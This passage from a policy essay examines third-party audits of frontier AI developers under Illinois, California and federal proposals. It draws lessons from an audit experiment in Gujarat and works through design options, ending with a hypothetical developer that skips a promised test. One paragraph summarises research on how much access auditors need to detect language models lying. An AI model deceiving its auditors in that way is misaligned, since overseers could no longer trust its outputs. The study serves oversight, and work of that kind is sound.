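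California passed two further laws in September 2026. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators, explains how they work together. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for "independent verification organizations", a common American term for AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bans unregistered auditors from performing the audits it covers. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give its report to the audited company, and the state publishes information about the auditor rather than the report.

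Virginia's HB 797 is a step further back. It tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law.

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for outside evaluations of some models but not for a yearly audit of the company. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press, but it is also voluntary.

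| Rule | Is an outside audit required? | What must developers publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary and redacted audit report |
| California SB 53 | No | Framework and transparency reports |
| California SB 813 | No, it sets up work on standards for auditors | No audit findings |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No audit findings |
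| New York RAISE Act | No, after the removal of an audit clause | Framework and transparency reports |
| Virginia HB 797 | No, it orders a study | Nothing |
| EU code of practice | No, but some models need outside evaluation | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| White House accord | Promised, but not legally binding | Nothing by law |

Only Illinois requires both an audit and publication. Anyone can read a report on a company's website, so the law will have effects outside Illinois. California and Virginia are working on who may call themselves an auditor and what standards auditors should follow, which Illinois mostly left to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If an Illinois audit of a company in San Francisco falls under AB 1405, the auditor will have to register in California.

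### The argument over the bill

Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the audit requirement. They called it premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, said in December that legislators first needed to define what an audit would measure. He suggested building on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

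The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this argument weak because auditors and developers have until 2028 to prepare, and a legal requirement should bring auditors into the market and encourage them to develop methods. The Center also suggests that the Agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

I think the trade groups are right that the first audits will probably be poor. The EU's first platform audits were often weak for the same reason, but they were public, so outsiders could point out what the auditors had skipped. Waiting for agreed standards would postpone that criticism, and companies that dislike audits would have little reason to speed up work on the standards.

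Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. They may have believed in it, but they also had less to lose than some competitors because both already published frameworks and gave outside assessors access. Their support is some evidence that developers can tolerate the requirement, though it is also consistent with the requirement being mild.

Another objection is that developers in Illinois choose and pay their own auditors, so the hope of being hired again could still make an auditor lenient. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wants his state to regulate frontier developers, said lawmakers there were considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest.

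The industry's broader complaint is that companies would have to follow 50 different sets of rules. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on the assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it doesn't help much in judging a yearly audit of a few very large companies.

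### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement in which it argued that federal rules already displace some state AI laws.

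None of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress can, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

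Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have since proposed a federal audit system in exchange for limits on state AI laws. Their draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen certain state AI laws for three years. More than 200 state legislators, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. The federal audit would have been tougher than the one in Illinois. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office describes federally licensed auditors who would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed it. They would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, and state attorneys general could ask to receive every report.

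In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Whether it would block Illinois's audits could depend on the meaning of "new", since the state passed its law in 2026 but the audits start in 2028. According to Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stand until their federal replacements were ready.

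The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, and on the 19th Trahan published an outline of a federal law that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. A federal law does not look imminent, and at the December panel that Keith covered, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive one within a year.

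If Congress does pass such a law, Illinois may have to decide whether the federal audit or its own protects the public better. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law with "substantially equivalent" or stricter audit requirements, but that clause does not mention publication. A federal auditor might judge whether safeguards are good enough but report only to officials, while an Illinois auditor checks whether a developer keeps its promises and the public can read most of the result. The Agency could therefore approve a federal audit whose findings the public never sees.

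## How a publication duty for frontier developers could be designed

Under the Illinois Act, a frontier developer picks its auditor, pays the fee, posts the report, decides what to redact and may then ignore the recommendations. Legislators could change any one of these rules without changing the others. Some changes would cost very little, while others would need a regulator with expert staff.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

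A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick people it trusts with its secrets, and will probably show them more. But an auditor hoping for another contract has a reason to go easy on the developer. Economists have measured the effect of this incentive in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996.

Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could lose its certification for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

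Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
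- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, which suggests that the rules caused the improvement rather than better auditors.

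About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the match.

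Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The experiment also did not test publication. The reports went to a regulator that could fine or close a plant, and the plants presumably cleaned up because they expected it to learn the truth. The result is a good reason to make audits reliable before deciding who reads them.

Copying the scheme for AI would be difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and a second team could measure the same chimney days later. A random draw among a few AI auditors might send biosecurity specialists to examine a company's network monitoring. It would be more practical for a regulator to assign an auditor from a qualified shortlist for a fixed term, perhaps three years, at a preset fee. Developers already share the cost of running the Illinois Act, so the state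 could collect audit fees in a similar way.

A fixed term would prevent a developer from dropping a critical auditor after a year, as X did in Europe. But a regulator could choose an auditor badly or for political reasons, so the developer should be able to object to one with a conflict of interest or poor security.

Legislators who find this too intrusive could leave the choice to developers and give the regulator a reserve power to send in its own auditor. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) points to a precedent in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, which lets the European Commission appoint outside auditors for its inspections.

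### Who publishes and who redacts

A report on the developer's own website is easy for customers to find, and the developer pays for posting it. But the developer also chooses the publication date and the surrounding text. If the auditor publishes instead, it controls the wording but risks being sued over it. A regulator can put every company's reports in one place and give each finding a permanent number. But a regulator could also delay a report that embarrasses a company the government favours, so the law should set the publication date.

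It would probably be best for the regulator to publish the findings and for the developer to link to them from its site. The Illinois rule that lets a developer write the summary would be easy to change. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that in the financial sector the reviewer often writes the summary, which reduces bias.

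Rules for redaction are harder to design. If a regulator decided every redaction, it would need staff who could judge whether a sentence about a model's internals helps an attacker, and each dispute would delay the report. The law could instead define the categories in which a developer may propose redactions, and require the auditor to state publicly whether those redactions hide anything important to its conclusions. The regulator would then need fewer staff, because it would rule only on disputes.

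The law could also forbid anyone to redact the existence of a fault, its severity, or whether the developer has fixed it. This would help honest developers too, since readers may suspect that redactions hide bad news even when they do not.

### Whether a regulator gets the full text

A regulator cannot settle those disputes without the full report, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for any Illinois body to see it. The best argument against giving it to the state is that every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Homewood and colleagues add that a company may censor itself if it knows officials will read the details.

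Illinois has already accepted some of that risk. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. The agency must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Adding the audit report would extend a system that the text already requires. Officials could read the most dangerous pages at the developer's office, a condition the Act already allows developers to impose on auditors.

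Even the most thorough option that Homewood and colleagues suggest for voluntary reviews would publish only a summary and share the detailed results privately. Illinois does almost the opposite. The strongest design would publish a report as Illinois does and privately give the regulator a full copy.

### Deadlines for answers and repairs

Thirty days is a reasonable limit for a developer's public response. English councils have a month to hold a public meeting on an adverse report, and EU platforms have a month to answer their auditors. A developer will already have discussed the draft with its auditor, so it should know by then whether it accepts each finding. A longer deadline would allow a better plan, but the developer might release another model in the meantime. The law can give the developer 30 days to publish its decision on each finding and a completion date, and let it provide the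 technical details later.

Some findings need to reach the regulator sooner. In Illinois, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But these rules don't cover a dangerous weakness that has not yet caused an incident. An auditor that finds one could be required to inform the regulator within 72 hours as well.

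To track repairs, it would be better to have the auditor return by the repair deadline and repeat the failed test than to rely on the developer's own reports or wait for the next yearly audit. Self-reporting is the cheapest option, but it leaves the public with only the developer's word. The yearly audit is more reliable but comes much too late. The regulator could then have a different auditor recheck a random sample, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, since the original auditor may be reluctant to say that a repair it recommended did not work.

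### When publication should wait

A report that explains how to get past a safeguard could help criminals do it. This is the best reason to delay publication, but it does not justify withholding the whole finding. For example, an auditor could publish that a system for detecting stolen passwords missed most of the tests, but keep the test inputs private. The public would learn a good deal from this, while attackers would get little they could use.

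The regulator of American accounting firms keeps some criticisms confidential and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems, though publication has taken years in practice. Applying the same rule to security flaws would reveal how to exploit a flaw while it was still unfixed. Technical details that would help attackers should instead stay private until someone has verified the repair.

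The regulator can still threaten to publish text that is sensitive but not dangerous, such as emails in which managers put off a repair. It would publish those emails only if the developer failed to repair the fault within, say, 90 days. If the developer met the deadline, the public would not see the emails, but it would know from the start that the fault existed.

### What happens if the developer does nothing

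A fine is simple, but a company that earns billions may prefer paying it to fixing the problem. A penalty that grows each day until the auditor confirms the fix would make delay more expensive. Time matters more than money to a company racing its competitors, so Homewood and colleagues consider a stronger response, in which a company holds back certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies with its framework in key areas it named before the review. They discuss this as a voluntary choice, but a law could require it.

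If a reported fault can delay a release, a company in a hurry may make a poor repair to get its product out. An auditor may also hesitate to report a fault that would hold up a major release. It would help if the auditor only reported faults and the regulator decided whether they should delay the release.

Illinois has a milder option. Its Act already bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which the developer renews every year. Legislators could require the developer to publicly answer every finding from the previous audit before renewing. Officials would only have to check that each finding had an answer, without judging how safe the model was.

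### Who could question a developer

In Britain, a committee of MPs can question the senior official responsible for a failing department. For AI developers, the nearest substitute is a regulator that has the full audit report and can demand documents throughout the year. But the regulator needs staff who understand the developers' answers, and it may grow sympathetic to the few companies it supervises.

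A committee of the state legislature could question developers once a year about unresolved audit findings. The auditor has to assess whether the senior staff responsible for the safety framework have real authority, so the committee would know whom to call. The committee could not cut the company's budget, but it could tighten the law, and a refusal to appear would attract attention.

Directors can act quickly on audit findings because they can dismiss an executive or stop a release. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving detailed findings to boards and to bodies such as Google DeepMind's internal AGI Safety Council. But directors deliberate in private and often share the executives' interest in an early release. Having a director sign the company's public response would at least prevent the board from claiming later that it was unaware of the findings.

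Insurers and large customers can put financial pressure on a developer. Brundage and colleagues want governments to buy frontier AI only from developers with explicit insurance for AI-related risks. Insurers could then raise a developer's premium after a bad audit. However, an insurer has little financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit, and the worst accidents could cost far more. Business customers already read security reports from Anthropic and OpenAI under non-disclosure agreements. They could ask for audit reports on the same terms, though a bank, for example, will probably worry more about its own data than about harm to strangers.

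None of these can replace a public regulator, because each can decide that a fault is someone else's responsibility. The law can assign that responsibility to a regulator, and the others can add pressure.

### Trade secrets and legal liability

Developers object that an auditor will learn how they build their models, even if the published report leaves this out. The risk is real. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though not all of those third parties were auditors. Companies can reduce the risk by logging which files an auditor opens and dividing sensitive material among several people.

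Auditors may also need less access than they ask for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their access to a model's inner workings, the number of queries they could make and their computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. In detecting lies by four language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit of seeing the model's inner workings.

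But access was decisive for detecting a developer passing off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. A developer could therefore offer less access and more computing time for a routine test, but not when the auditor has to rule out tampering. The experiments used small classifiers and openly available language models, so the exact trade-offs may differ for frontier systems.

Publishing audit findings could expose companies to liability, because the state and injured people could use the findings in court. Companies may respond by hiring law firms as auditors, since legal privilege can sometimes keep an investigation's findings secret. A publication duty should therefore state that privilege does not cover the required report.

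In return for publication, the law could reduce the state's penalty for a fault that the developer repaired on time, while leaving victims free to sue. US federal courts already generally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, so a developer does not admit fault by making one. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established best practices. Without that protection, an auditor might remove a true but damaging statement for fear of a lawsuit.

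### Weak auditors and unsettled standards

Auditors in Gujarat softened their findings by reporting numbers just under the limit. An auditor of an AI developer could do it through mild wording, such as calling a broken safeguard "an opportunity for improvement". Publication may make this worse, because a developer will fight harder over a sentence that the public will read.

A publication duty would work better with fixed, clearly defined severity grades and a rule that auditors disclose which findings they dropped after showing the developer a draft. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting regulator, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. To keep staff candid, auditors can publish their conclusions without identifying the employees who helped them.

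Few auditors are qualified, but they would have few companies to audit. Twelve had published safety frameworks by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues, and the revenue threshold in Illinois may exclude some developers. Large accounting firms know how to check whether a company followed its procedures but have little expertise in frontier AI, while specialist evaluators tend to understand frontier AI but have little experience with such checks. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. Each firm can then blame the other for what the team misses, so the law should make one lead auditor answerable for the whole report.

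The lack of agreed standards matters less when an audit only checks whether a company kept its promises, as in Illinois. The auditor can make vague promises easier to check by turning each one into specific questions, such as whether the company reviewed its list of threats every three months, and publishing the questions with the answers.

Audits under a publication duty can become a formality. Terzis and colleagues fear that traditional audit firms will standardise and dilute the more ambitious methods researchers have developed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Auditors should therefore be free to criticise a developer for weak commitments as well as broken ones. Until standards settle, the law could require developers to publish such criticism without penalising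 them for it.

A yearly report will also go out of date as the models it describes change. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. The yearly audit could concentrate on things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release. A much shorter check before each major release could confirm that the company had run the tests it promised. Staff tend to behave better when they expect an audit, which is useful just before a release. The check would have to be quick, or developers would have good reason to complain about delay.

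### The limits on compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the power of American governments to make companies speak, not just their power to silence them. The case most relevant to a publication duty is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned a California law requiring large social media platforms to report to the state's Attorney General twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state would then publish the reports.

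In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that California compelled companies to state opinions on controversial subjects and had less intrusive ways to inform the public. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting requirements.

A developer could argue that an audit report on catastrophic risk is similar, since people disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. The best reply relies on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case that gives governments more freedom to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. A compliance audit, which might check whether a developer ran a test it had publicly promised to run, would be easier to defend in court than an audit of whether its safeguards are good enough,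 because the first reports facts and the second is closer to opinion. However, the public would learn less from a compliance audit.

If the auditor sends its report to a regulator and the regulator posts it, the developer does not have to present someone else's criticism on its own website. This would not remove every objection, because California's Attorney General was also going to publish the platforms' reports. But those reports contained the companies' own statements, whereas an audit contains the auditor's. The developer's compulsory response could also be limited to the facts of whether it will make the recommended change and by when. Requiring it to explain its views on AI risk would invite a legal challenge.

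Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind courts in Illinois, but they do bind federal courts in California, where several leading developers are based. A California copy of the Illinois law would therefore be harder to defend in court than the original.

### A skipped test under two versions of the law

In a hypothetical example, a large developer called Larkfield promises in its safety framework that, before every release, an outside team will test whether the new model can break into a company's network on its own. The team is busy until April 2028, so Larkfield releases the model on 1 March without the test. An auditor discovers this during the first yearly audit.

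The auditor's report contains two sensitive passages. One gives early internal results on which kinds of network the model attacks most successfully, information that would help a criminal. The other quotes emails in which managers decided not to wait for the test, and publishing those would only embarrass Larkfield.

The table compares the Illinois Act with a revised version that gives the regulator the full report, requires a public response within 30 days and makes publication of some sensitive details depend on the repair.

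| Date | Illinois Act | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | Larkfield releases the model with a transparency report, which must say how far outside evaluators were involved. | The same |
| 5 September 2028 | The auditor gives its report to Larkfield. | The auditor gives the full report to Larkfield, its board and the Agency. |
| 5 October 2028 | Larkfield must have published a summary and a redacted report by now, and sent the redacted report to the Agency and the Attorney General. | The Agency publishes the report without the two passages. Larkfield publishes its response and promises to complete the test by 3 November. |
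| 4 December 2028 | Nothing is due. | The 90-day repair deadline arrives. The auditor checks whether the test took place and sends the Agency the result. |
| 1 January 2029 | The Agency's first yearly report is due, but it does not have to mention Larkfield. | The Agency's report lists every finding that is still open, and a legislative committee can question Larkfield about them. |
| Autumn 2029 | If the second audit takes as long as the first, the public may now learn whether Larkfield ran the test. | The second audit checks whether Larkfield ran the test before its later releases. |

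Under the Illinois Act, a careful reader might notice the missing outside test in March, but Larkfield could make the gap hard to see by describing other outside work. In October, Larkfield could black out both passages on security grounds, and the Attorney General could not easily tell that one of them contained only embarrassing emails.

The Attorney General could still sue over the broken promise, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). But the Act sets no deadline for deciding whether to sue. Meanwhile, Larkfield could delete the promise from its framework, publish a justification within 30 days and never run the test.

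Under the revised version, deleting the promise would not close the finding. If Larkfield ran the test by 4 December, the Agency would mark the finding as repaired, and the emails would stay private. If not, the Agency would publish the emails, and a daily penalty would begin. Either way, details about vulnerable networks would stay private as long as they could help an attacker.

Nine months after the model's release, the late test might also show that it can break into company networks. Larkfield would then have to add safeguards or withdraw the model, and the finding would stay open until the auditor confirmed that it had done so. Under the Illinois Act, Larkfield would not have to tell the public about such a result until its next model release or audit.
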